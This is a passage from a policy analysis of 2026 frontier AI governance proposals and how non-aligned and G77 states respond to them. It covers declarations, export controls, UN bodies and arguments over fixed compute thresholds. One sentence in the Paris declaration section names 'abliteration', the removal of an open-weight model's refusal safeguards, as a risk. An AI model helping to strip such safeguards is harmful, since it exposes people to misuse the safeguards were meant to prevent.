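The signatories again differ between sources. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and says the list was still being updated. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine governments, but omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral appear on both lists. Bahrain and Sierra Leone are the only NAM members among the signatories.

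The wording changed too. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the urgent priorities. The Dutch version and the host's own page, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification. But the commitments that follow rely on national authorities and outside evaluators, with no international inspectors.

Developers that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". They also promised to have mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. Covering these stages goes further than testing before release, because a company could use a dangerous model internally for months without releasing it.

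Four parts of the declaration matter particularly to states that would only be users:

- **Test results.** Signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a common format, and create a public repository. A government with no testing institute could use these for free.
- **National standards.** Developers must comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. A country without an AI regulator would probably end up recognising another country's standards.
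- **Harm across borders.** Governments recognise that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, even when it happens abroad. This could eventually help a foreign victim to get compensation, although the declaration creates no right to it.
- **Open-weight models.** Developers acknowledge the risk that users will strip out a model's safeguards, for example by "abliteration", which disables its tendency to refuse requests. They want to address this while preserving the benefits of open weights, but don't explain how. A strict answer could mean fewer open-weight models for other countries to use.

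*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. Without shared limits, two signatories could get the same result from the same test on the same model and still disagree about whether the model was safe to release. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

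### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which have authority over nearly all frontier developers, have so far preferred to deal with each other. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

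Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation, warning that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Yet Trump also said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that he gave no details.

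Bessent described a more specific agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained it, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). If both governments stand by the agreement, it would extend a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

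Trump's opposition to a global body with authority over American companies does not rule out a deal with Beijing. Such a deal could mean that just two governments settle the guardrails and then present them to the rest of the world, much as the superpowers did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But so far the United States and China have published no joint draft and asked nothing of other states. Their incident channel could help other countries only if the two governments passed the warnings on.

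Both have signed much broader texts, including a statement on "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI that 86 countries backed after a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The statement contains no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*.

### Proposals from inside the industry

Some of the most restrictive ideas come from people who build frontier models. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under government supervision. Nine days later, the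 Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on something similar. Foreign users would benefit if the vetting worked, but their governments would have little say over which risks a US-led body looked for.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that leads to their successors. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The tools would presumably need ways to check that competitors had slowed down too, and those checks could reach any country with large data centres.

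Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a slowdown and proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators in their laboratories. The government could block a risky training run. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A company that made two such jumps in a year would wait four to six months in total.

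Amodei opposes a general pause, and the waiting period would apply to a model's use in AI research. It would not necessarily delay a customer in Nairobi who wants to use the model for something else. The power to block training could have a larger effect abroad, because nobody in any country could buy a model that was never trained. Foreign developers outside the law's reach could keep training their own models, so Washington would have a strong reason to seek the same limits elsewhere.

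The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's September call. But according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation for their own benefit.

More than 60 civil society organisations and experts want a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. A moratorium could apply equally to every country, but unless it also restricted existing models, the countries now ahead would keep the best ones, much as the nuclear powers kept their weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

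### Controls on chips and models

The US government already decides who may buy the best American chips. It restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it required licences for sales to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, partly to stop buyers there from passing chips on to China.

The main test in the 2023 rules multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

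1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The threshold is 4,800, so the H100 is more than three times over it.

In January 2025 the departing Biden administration published a rule to control AI chip sales worldwide. Eighteen close partners could have bought chips freely. Most other countries would have faced a national cap on ordinary sales of roughly 50,000 H100s over three years. This group included India and the United Arab Emirates, but also Poland and Switzerland. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

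The United States then turned to individual deals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. In January 2026 it also eased the rules for China. For chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, it began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, and it capped the quantity.

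Washington has also tried to promote exports. Under a programme that Trump ordered in July 2025, American companies can offer foreign buyers packages of chips, models and software, with federal help on financing. Countries that Washington trusts and that can pay can get the technology this way, but such deals favour buyers with money and political influence. The abandoned ceiling was blunt and many governments resented it, but it would at least have let a poorer country know in advance how much it could buy.

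The United States coordinates supply chains for chips, minerals and energy with its partners through Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025. Several non-aligned states have joined. In November 2026, the United States and nine other participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, which provides for closer coordination on sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply-chain security, according to *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* in Science and Technology Daily. This Chinese state newspaper is openly hostile to the pact and would have had every reason to highlight an outright ban on sales, but it mentions none. It also quotes a Spanish think tank's view that the group's earlier declaration had no means of implementation. China's foreign ministry responded to the new declaration by saying that countries should not form exclusive blocs in AI.

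A month earlier, on 16 October, China had proposed export controls of its own. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable and says one of its aims is to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

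The draft's controls would apply if a Chinese company installed a restricted model abroad, but not if foreign users connected to it through an app or a programming interface, which the supplier can switch off. An Indonesian ministry could therefore use the model remotely without triggering the controls, but they would apply if it wanted the company to install the model in Jakarta to keep sensitive data in the country.

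The draft is less strict on open-weight models. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports, though Beijing would gain some control over future releases.

### The UN and China's proposed organisation

The UN process is open to every government. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks without prescribing policies. Its mandate excludes military AI. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

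The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027. Governments, companies and researchers can exchange views there, but the meeting cannot impose rules. Rebecca Finlay, who helped lead its discussion of safe and secure AI, believes the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks already exists (Finlay, 2026, *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*).

These bodies could give poorer countries independent evidence and a place to object to others' proposals. Those countries would also need money for equipment and training. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries. It would depend on voluntary contributions, as did the unsuccessful Vienna fund of 1979.

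China wants a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, which its premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025. The government suggested Shanghai as the headquarters. Chinese officials presented the organisation as a response to the Global South's wish to close the gap in AI, and their plans emphasised cooperation, shared standards and help with building capacity. The proposal is likely to appeal to governments that want technology more than restrictions. But an organisation that set no limits on frontier models would not be a frontier AI regime, even if nearly every country joined.

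### The proposals compared

| Initiative | Who drafted it? | Whom does it bind? | What would it restrict? | What does it offer states without frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Finland and Norway | Nobody | Release of untested models | Access to expertise and trusted evaluation |
| Technology stability board | Canada | Nobody yet | Undecided | Undecided; possibly shared lessons from incidents |
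| Paris declaration | France, with other governments and companies | Signatories, by political promise only | Unsafe practices by developers, without common risk limits | Public test results and methods |
| US–China dialogue | United States and China | At most, those two | Nothing specific in writing | Nothing specific |
| US-led standards body | Demis Hassabis | Frontier developers, if adopted | Release of models that fail vetting | The benefit of vetting, without a clear say in it |
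| *Pacing the Frontier* | AI company employees | Nobody; it is a request to Washington | Eventually, the speed of automated AI development | A possible role in an international effort |
| Amodei's plan | Dario Amodei | Frontier developers, if it becomes law | Risky training and rapid use of new models in AI research | Lower risk; its main measures do not include access |
| US chip controls | United States | Exporters, and buyers through licence conditions | Sales of advanced chips | Licensed purchases and export packages |
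| San Francisco Declaration | United States and nine Pax Silica partners | Signatories, by political promise | No specific ban; closer coordination on sensitive technology | Supply-chain cooperation for participants |
| China's draft export controls | China | Exporters in China | Some transfers and foreign installations of AI technology | Continued online access and simpler licensing for open-source exports |
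| UN panel and Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly | Nobody | Nothing | Evidence and a seat in the discussion |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | Nobody under the 2025 proposal | Nothing under the 2025 proposal | Cooperation and help with building capacity |

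## What do non-aligned states say about AI, and which agreements have they joined?

In 2026, non-aligned governments talked about AI far more than they signed agreements on it. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the UN debate that September, said 128 delegations had raised the subject, up from five in 2022, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). These governments' speeches are a fair guide to what they would ask for in a negotiation, but they don't always match the agreements the governments sign, which are better evidence of which powers they want to work with.

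### Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping

Pakistan gave the fullest response to the idea of slowing frontier AI. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, spoke on 23 September at a Security Council meeting that France convened. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also urged governments at the meeting to cooperate.

Dar accepted much of the case for caution. He welcomed the recognition that no single company or country could manage the risks alone, and that competition was driving a race nobody could win safely, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026). Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that his first priority was to keep humans in control at every stage of AI's design and use. He wanted humans to limit how fast AI's capabilities grow and which ones it acquires, which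 is close to a definition of pacing.

But he made it a condition that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If a few countries set the pace while restrictions held the others back, he said, existing divides would get worse and a safety agenda could become "a strategy of technological exclusion". Everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so the decisions could not rest with "a handful of companies or capitals". He wanted governments to settle these questions in UN forums open to every state.

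There are two complaints here, that a restriction holds other countries back and that one government decides it alone, and a given proposal might raise only one of them. Amodei's waiting period would slow American developers and leave Pakistan free to catch up, so it would not hold others back in the way Dar described, but it would still be a decision made in one capital. American chip controls raise both complaints, because Washington decides on its own and the buyers bear the restrictions. Dar did not say whether he would accept a slowdown that raised only one.

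He also called for military restraint and confidence-building measures, because AI could leave commanders less time to decide and make miscalculation more likely. Pakistan borders a nuclear-armed rival, which gives it a practical reason to want some limits on AI, whoever drafts them.

### What other members asked for

Most of the other speeches gave less detail. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the main lines from several of them.

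Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules, and linked this to the continent's critical minerals, which he wants Africans to process themselves. DR Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, also mentioned minerals, including cobalt, of which her country is by far the largest producer. She supported a proposed fund to build AI capacity. At the Security Council, her foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to developing countries becoming "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or simply receiving standards they had little part in writing.

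Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, came closest to the language of the 1970s when he asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access to modern technology.

India and Nigeria seemed more concerned with keeping their freedom of action. India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models. He also spoke as a prospective supplier, offering to make AI part of India's partnerships with the Global South. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, read out a statement from President Bola Tinubu: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Tinubu acknowledged that AI could be used to wage war but put more weight on healthcare, farming and education. Nigeria's speech was the least favourable of all these to a regime built around safety.

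Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, made a similar point at a conference in Shanghai in July. "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning," he said, according to Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*. Mongolia is a NAM member, but Enkhbayar no longer speaks for its government.

Members also disagreed about where to make the rules. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, told the Security Council that AI's effects on war and sovereignty put it "squarely within the purview of the Council", and that the Council should not wait for a collapse before organising a defence. He warned against both too much regulation and too little, as The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports. The Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can each veto its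 resolutions. Making rules there is hard to reconcile with Dar's demand for universal participation, although Liberia may just have wanted somebody to act.

Several countries outside the movement took much the same positions, so these views are not unique to non-aligned states. Türkiye, a NATO member, went further than most NAM speakers by calling for a UN convention on AI. South Korea proposed a global AI hub so that no country would miss out on the basic benefits. Argentina, which left the movement in 1991, opposed regulating AI pre-emptively. Of these four, only Japan pointed to rules that a smaller group had already written, the Hiroshima principles for generative AI.

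### What the groups agreed on

The Non-Aligned Movement's *Kampala Declaration* (2025), which foreign ministers adopted that October, has two passages that bear on AI rules without naming AI. In the first, the ministers called for a stronger voice for developing countries in economic "decision-making, norm-setting and global economic governance". In the second, they insisted that any binding framework on information technology and international security be negotiated within the UN, by consensus, with all states participating equally.

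The consensus requirement would protect members from rules they had not accepted. It would also let a single government block a treaty, and the United States rejected international controls on AI outright at the Security Council in September. If the movement applied this requirement to frontier AI, it might get no rules.

The Kampala ministers also said that closer regional cooperation could promote technology transfer. In 1974 developing countries had mainly demanded it from the industrial powers, and the G77 still looks mainly to developed countries for it. At the first consultations on the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 13 January 2026, the Group of 77 (2026) asked for financing, training and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries".

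Uruguay delivered the group's longest statement on AI in New York on 8 May. The Group of 77 (2026) asked for "adequate, predictable and accessible" funding, technology transfer "on fair and equitable terms", and better access to data, computing resources and "foundational models", the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. It said that any approach that excluded most of the world's population was neither sustainable nor acceptable, and that AI governance should "support, rather than constrain, development pathways".

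The group was much milder on technology denial. It said that measures restricting technology flows "must be carefully examined", but did not demand their removal. This may be because some G77 members were already buying advanced American chips under licence and did not want a dispute with Washington. Another possible reason is that China, on whose behalf the group also speaks, would propose its own export controls on AI five months later. The group also complained that a few countries and companies controlled AI's data, infrastructure and computing power, but it spared China by placing them "mainly" in the North.

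In one respect the G77 asked for more regulation than there is now, saying that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks". This supports binding rules in general much more clearly than it supports binding rules on frontier models specifically. The next sentence of the statement is about preventing discrimination, bias and exclusion while keeping AI safe and reliable, and the group did not propose limits on training or release.

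The group also did not revive the code of conduct. Neither of these G77 statements would place any duty on the companies that own the models, although placing duties on companies was the main point of the UNCTAD negotiations. The group's sense of grievance has changed less. In the Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), adopted on 25 September, ministers said that the inequitable trading, financial and technological systems that led to the group's foundation "persist to this day".

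BRICS governments also focused on who gets to decide. In September 2025 their foreign ministers called for AI governance under the UN, with real participation by developing countries and regard for national sovereignty and equitable access, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). A year later in New Delhi, the leaders promised to seek more representation for developing countries in "global decision-making processes and structures", according to the text reproduced in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026).

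### What India did when it held the summit

India had a chance to set the agenda in February 2026, when it hosted the AI Impact Summit. The summit was the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023 with a meeting on AI safety, and the first held in the Global South. By March, 92 countries had signed the resulting New Delhi Declaration, according to *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), by Narayanan and Danish of the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* counts more than 90 countries and international organisations together, so the number of countries may be slightly lower.

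The first of the declaration's seven themes is "democratising AI resources". Safety comes under another, "secure and trusted AI". The signatories stressed respect for national sovereignty and took note of a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources.

India also obtained promises from companies that develop frontier models. They agreed to help governments understand how people use AI, and to test how well their models work in different languages and cultures. The tests might benefit a hospital in Tamil Nadu, because a model that gives sound medical advice in English can do worse in Tamil. India used its access to these companies to ask for better service, and neither commitment would delay a training run or a release.

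### The first UN dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, on 6 and 7 July, included many more countries than any of these groups. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador, which is a NAM observer, co-chaired it.

*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies (ODET), lists four areas where the chairs found that views were converging. The first is that AI holds promise for development, provided that countries build "capacity, not access alone". The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop and govern AI. The third is that human rights matter throughout, particularly the protection of children. The fourth is that no government,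 company or institution can govern AI alone.

The point about gaps contains much of what the G77 had wanted, but in softer words. In January the group had asked for technology transfer from developed countries. In July the chairs called for "access to relevant technologies and resources", without naming anyone who should provide it. The G77 wanted the UN to play "a central role" in AI governance, whereas the chairs described it as "a distinctive convening platform". The July wording is probably softer because it had to be acceptable to Western governments. The UNCTAD code was also softened as its negotiators looked for compromises.

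### How often each demand occurs

The table sorts the demands of eight NAM members and of four collective texts that deal specifically with AI. The states are Bangladesh, Barbados, DR Congo, India, Liberia, Nigeria, Pakistan and South Africa. The texts are the two G77 statements, the New Delhi Declaration and the four points from Geneva.

| Demand | Member states (of 8) | Collective texts (of 4) |
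|---|---|---|
| A voice in drafting | 4: Barbados, DR Congo, Pakistan, South Africa | 3: both G77 statements and, more weakly, the Geneva points |
| Access to technology or skills | 3: Bangladesh, DR Congo, Pakistan | 4: all |
| Money | 1: DR Congo | 3: both G77 statements and the Geneva points |
| National control | 2: India, Nigeria | 3: both G77 statements and the New Delhi Declaration |
| Restraint by the powers | 2: Liberia, Pakistan | 1: the G77 statement of May, in part |

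These are minimum counts, because press reports carry only a few lines of most speeches, and a minister with fifteen minutes to cover Gaza, debt and the climate may leave out a demand that the same government's diplomats press all year. Eight speakers are also a small share of the 128 delegations that mentioned AI. Some of the sorting is also debatable. Liberia wanted early action by the Security Council, which I counted as restraint, although its ambassador didn't ask any particular country to stop doing anything.

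Even so, all four collective texts include access, while only one comes close to including restraint. The NAM has demanded nuclear disarmament for decades in nearly every forum available to it, but these groups have not made a comparable demand of the countries that lead in AI. Perhaps their members do not yet see frontier models as dangerous in the way they saw nuclear weapons. They may also expect to use the models, whereas few of them ever expected to use nuclear weapons.

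### Who signed what

The agreements open to non-aligned states in 2026 came from rival sponsors. The table covers four of these agreements. It leaves out the New Delhi Declaration because so many countries signed it that the list of signatories does little to distinguish between them.

| Agreement | NAM members known to have signed | Others |
|---|---|---|
| China's World AI Cooperation Organization (July) | Indonesia, Pakistan | Kazakhstan, a NAM observer; 29 founding states in all |
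| Finnish and Norwegian call (September) | Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, United Arab Emirates | 15 countries and the president of the European Commission |
| Paris declaration (November) | Bahrain, Sierra Leone | Seven governments and several AI companies |
| San Francisco Declaration (November) | India, Qatar, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom |

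China proposed its organisation in 2025. The 29 founders signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, according to *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), an opinion piece on the Chinese state website China.org.cn. The article names only three of them, so the others may well include more NAM members.

Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists ten signatories. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also gives a total of ten. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, lists nine, omitting Singapore. It adds that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to join within days.

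India's signature is the hardest to reconcile with the G77's statements. In May the G77 complained about measures that restrict technology flows. In November India, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all G77 members, joined a declaration on protecting AI technology from unauthorised transfer. The declaration is easier to reconcile with Jaishankar's speech, because a country can claim the right to build its own models and still want to keep sensitive technology away from China. India did something similar with nuclear technology when it condemned the suppliers' rules for decades and then obtained an exemption from them.

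Pakistan's choice fits what Dar said about access but not what he said about participation. He wanted forums open to every state under the UN, yet in the same speech he praised an organisation whose 29 founders make up about 15% of the UN's membership. China is also one of the few countries that could act as a gatekeeper. The Chinese opinion piece argues that nuclear powers used safety as a pretext to create permanent haves and have-nots, but it doesn't mention that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state. China does offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, which would be seven or eight a year for each of the G77's 134 members if shared equally.

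South Africa was more consistent. Lamola asked for a stake in shaping the rules, and his government signed a call to explore an institution that has no rules yet. Two Nordic governments drafted the call, but governments that sign early have a better chance of influencing what comes next. Kenya may have reasoned the same way.

Five of the 120 NAM states (one in 24) signed the Finnish and Norwegian call at its launch, compared with 15 of the UN's 74 other members (about one in five). The gap doesn't show that the remaining 115 NAM states refused. The two European governments probably started with the partners they knew best, and most countries outside the movement didn't sign either.

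Nigeria, Barbados, Bangladesh and DR Congo are not listed as signatories of the call, the Paris declaration or the San Francisco Declaration. Their absence is consistent with their speeches but is weak evidence that they refused to join, since the United States chooses its partners in Pax Silica and may not have invited them.

Eight NAM members signed at least one of the three texts that Western governments sponsored. None of the texts is binding, so signing required little of them, though it does show some willingness to work with the sponsors. Nobody has yet asked a non-aligned state to accept a cap on its own data centres, so whether these eight would agree to one is unknown.

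### Do Fudan University's four types explain the choices?

In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026), two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, try to explain why countries in the Global South take such different positions. They argue that what a country can do with AI limits the policies it can realistically choose, and that it chooses among those policies according to its political preferences.

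They assess capability in five areas: infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulation. Countries fall into low, medium and medium-high tiers. There is no high tier, because virtually no country in their Global South comes near the United States or China across the board. They then look at national strategies, budgets and partnerships to work out each government's priorities. This produces four main types:

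- **Development-first** states have low to medium capability and want AI chiefly for things like farming, health and public services. Most African Union members belong here, including Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana.
- **Rule-balancing** states have medium capability and use non-binding regional guidelines to keep their options open. Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia are the core examples.
- **Sovereignty-shaping** states have enough money, market size or diplomatic influence to promote rules of their own. Cai and Guan include India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with South Africa on some issues.
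- **External-embedding** states have weak capability and take most of their rules from the European Union, UNESCO or regional organisations. Many are islands in the Pacific and the Caribbean.

The types fit the speeches reasonably well. India defended national models, as expected of a sovereignty-shaping state. Nigeria talked about farming and healthcare, and DR Congo asked for help with capacity. Barbados is a partial exception. Cai and Guan expect Caribbean states to be rule-takers because they lack the means, not the will, to shape rules, but Mottley demanded a part in writing them. However, she did so at the UN, and Barbados was due to host a meeting of the UN's scientific panel in November. Both facts fit Cai and Guan's view that small states rely on such platforms to be heard.

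These categories are a poor guide to which agreements states joined. Singapore and Indonesia are both rule-balancing states, but Singapore joined the American-led declaration and Indonesia helped found China's organisation. Among the development-first states, Kenya signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, while Nigeria did not sign it and dismissed paranoia about AI that same week. The sovereignty-shaping states also split. The United Arab Emirates signed both the call and the San Francisco Declaration, India signed only the declaration, South Africa signed only the call, and Saudi Arabia signed neither.

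Cai and Guan could reply that they never set out to predict which camp a country would join. They write that a country's choice of outside framework matters less than how much discretion it keeps. On that view, Singapore and Indonesia may be doing the same thing with different partners. This is a reasonable defence of the types as a description, but it makes them less useful to a diplomat who needs to know which governments will sign.

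Existing ties to the United States and China seem to explain the camps better. Qatar has long hosted a large American air base, the United Arab Emirates depends on American chip licences, and India has a disputed border with China. Pakistan gets most of its imported weapons from China. Such ties are easy to find after the fact, though. Singapore trades heavily with China, and Indonesian troops train with American ones every year, so someone who knew only those two facts might have guessed wrong about both countries' choices.

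Cai and Guan's forecast is more convincing than their categories. They doubt that the Global South will become a third pole in AI governance, and expect loose coalitions on issues such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages. These are all forms of access, the only demand made in all four collective texts. India and Pakistan, for example, could vote together for cheaper computing power while belonging to rival AI groupings.

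## Would they resist a frontier AI regime on the same grounds?

No state has yet had to accept or refuse a frontier AI regime. One way to predict what non-aligned states would do is to check which of their objections to earlier rules would still be sound. The answer depends on the rule, and most current proposals fall into three kinds. A testing rule requires developers to have a model evaluated before release. A development limit caps, licenses or slows the training of new models. An export control stops companies from selling chips or models to certain buyers abroad.

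### Limits that bind latecomers

India objected that the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while everyone else had to do without. The AI version of the argument is:

1. Companies in the leading countries trained powerful models before any limit existed, and they would keep those models.
2. A limit would stop or delay other countries that tried to train equally powerful ones.
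3. A rule is unfair if it denies others what its authors keep, unless the authors give up something comparable.
4. So the limit would be unfair.

How much a limit would hold back other countries depends on the threshold. A rule could, for example, require a licence for every training run above 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used this number, which *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls arbitrary, and his administration's 2025 export rule used it again to decide which models to control.

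In training, Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its top speed with 16-bit numbers. The run would therefore take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

or about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. The table shows the cost, first with round figures and then with recent ones.

| | Round figures | Late 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
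| Rent per chip-hour | $2.00 | $2.95 |
| Cost of the run now | $139 million | $205 million |
| Yearly fall in the price of compute | 30% | 33% |
| Cost of the same run after five years | $23 million | $28 million |

The recent rent comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The yearly fall comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Trends in AI* shows chip performance per dollar growing 49% a year. That growth cuts the price of each operation by about a third each year.

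So a training run that few organisations can afford today could be within reach of many national laboratories by 2031, and it would still need a licence. Some newcomers could reach the threshold much sooner. The 35,000 GB300 chips that the Emirati company G42 may buy are each about two and a half times as fast as an H100. If G42 used them all to train one model, it could pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks.

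If the threshold moved with the frontier instead, a laboratory with $28 million to spend in five years' time would not need a licence. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, and frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued for five years and regulators always set the threshold at a fifth of the largest run, a run at the threshold would cost about $87 billion, even with cheaper chips. Growth that fast may not last, but if the largest run only doubled each year, the cost would still be nearly $900 million.

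Forecasts of the number of models support the same conclusion. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected that 45 to 148 models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. A rule limited to models within a factor of ten of the largest training run would cover about 14 to 16 a year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected more than 200 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2030.

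Neither forecast divides the models by country, and many will come from the same American and Chinese companies, which would need a licence for each new model. A fixed threshold would therefore exempt only the models these companies trained before the rule began. It would probably still be harder on newcomers, who would have to go through licensing without income from an existing product to pay for it.

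The calculation also leaves out a lot:

- Rents don't fall steadily. The H100's rose 22% in a month to $3.28 in September, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. In October one index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 while the typical advertised rate was $3.53, as EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported.
- The 49% figure uses purchase prices and peak speeds, not rents and real performance. Epoch AI gives a range of 36% to 66%, which puts the cost after five years anywhere between $16 million and $44 million.
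- Staff, data and failed experiments cost extra.
- A country that can't obtain chips can't train a model at any price.

Better training methods weaken the objection. A laboratory in 2031 could probably match today's frontier models with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so it would need the licence only if it wanted to train a better model.

Regulators could also reply that a model capable of helping someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous in 2031 as in 2026, whoever trained it. A threshold that rose with the frontier would leave such models unregulated as soon as larger ones appeared. This is a good reason for a fixed threshold, but it applies equally to models the leaders already have. If the rule exempts those, the complaint about unequal treatment is justified.

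The objection therefore applies to a fixed development limit that exempts existing models. It is weak against something like Dario Amodei's waiting period, which would mainly slow companies already at the frontier, and against a testing rule, because the companies that release the most frontier models would face the most tests. An export control is unequal by design, since the exporting country doesn't ration its own companies.

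### Rules that others wrote

In 1978 nuclear exporters published conditions of sale that no developing country had helped negotiate. A non-aligned government could make a similar complaint about AI:

1. A state should have a real part in making any rule that limits what it may do.
2. A few governments and companies are drafting the rules for frontier AI.
3. Those rules would limit what other states may do.
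4. So other states have good reason to reject them.

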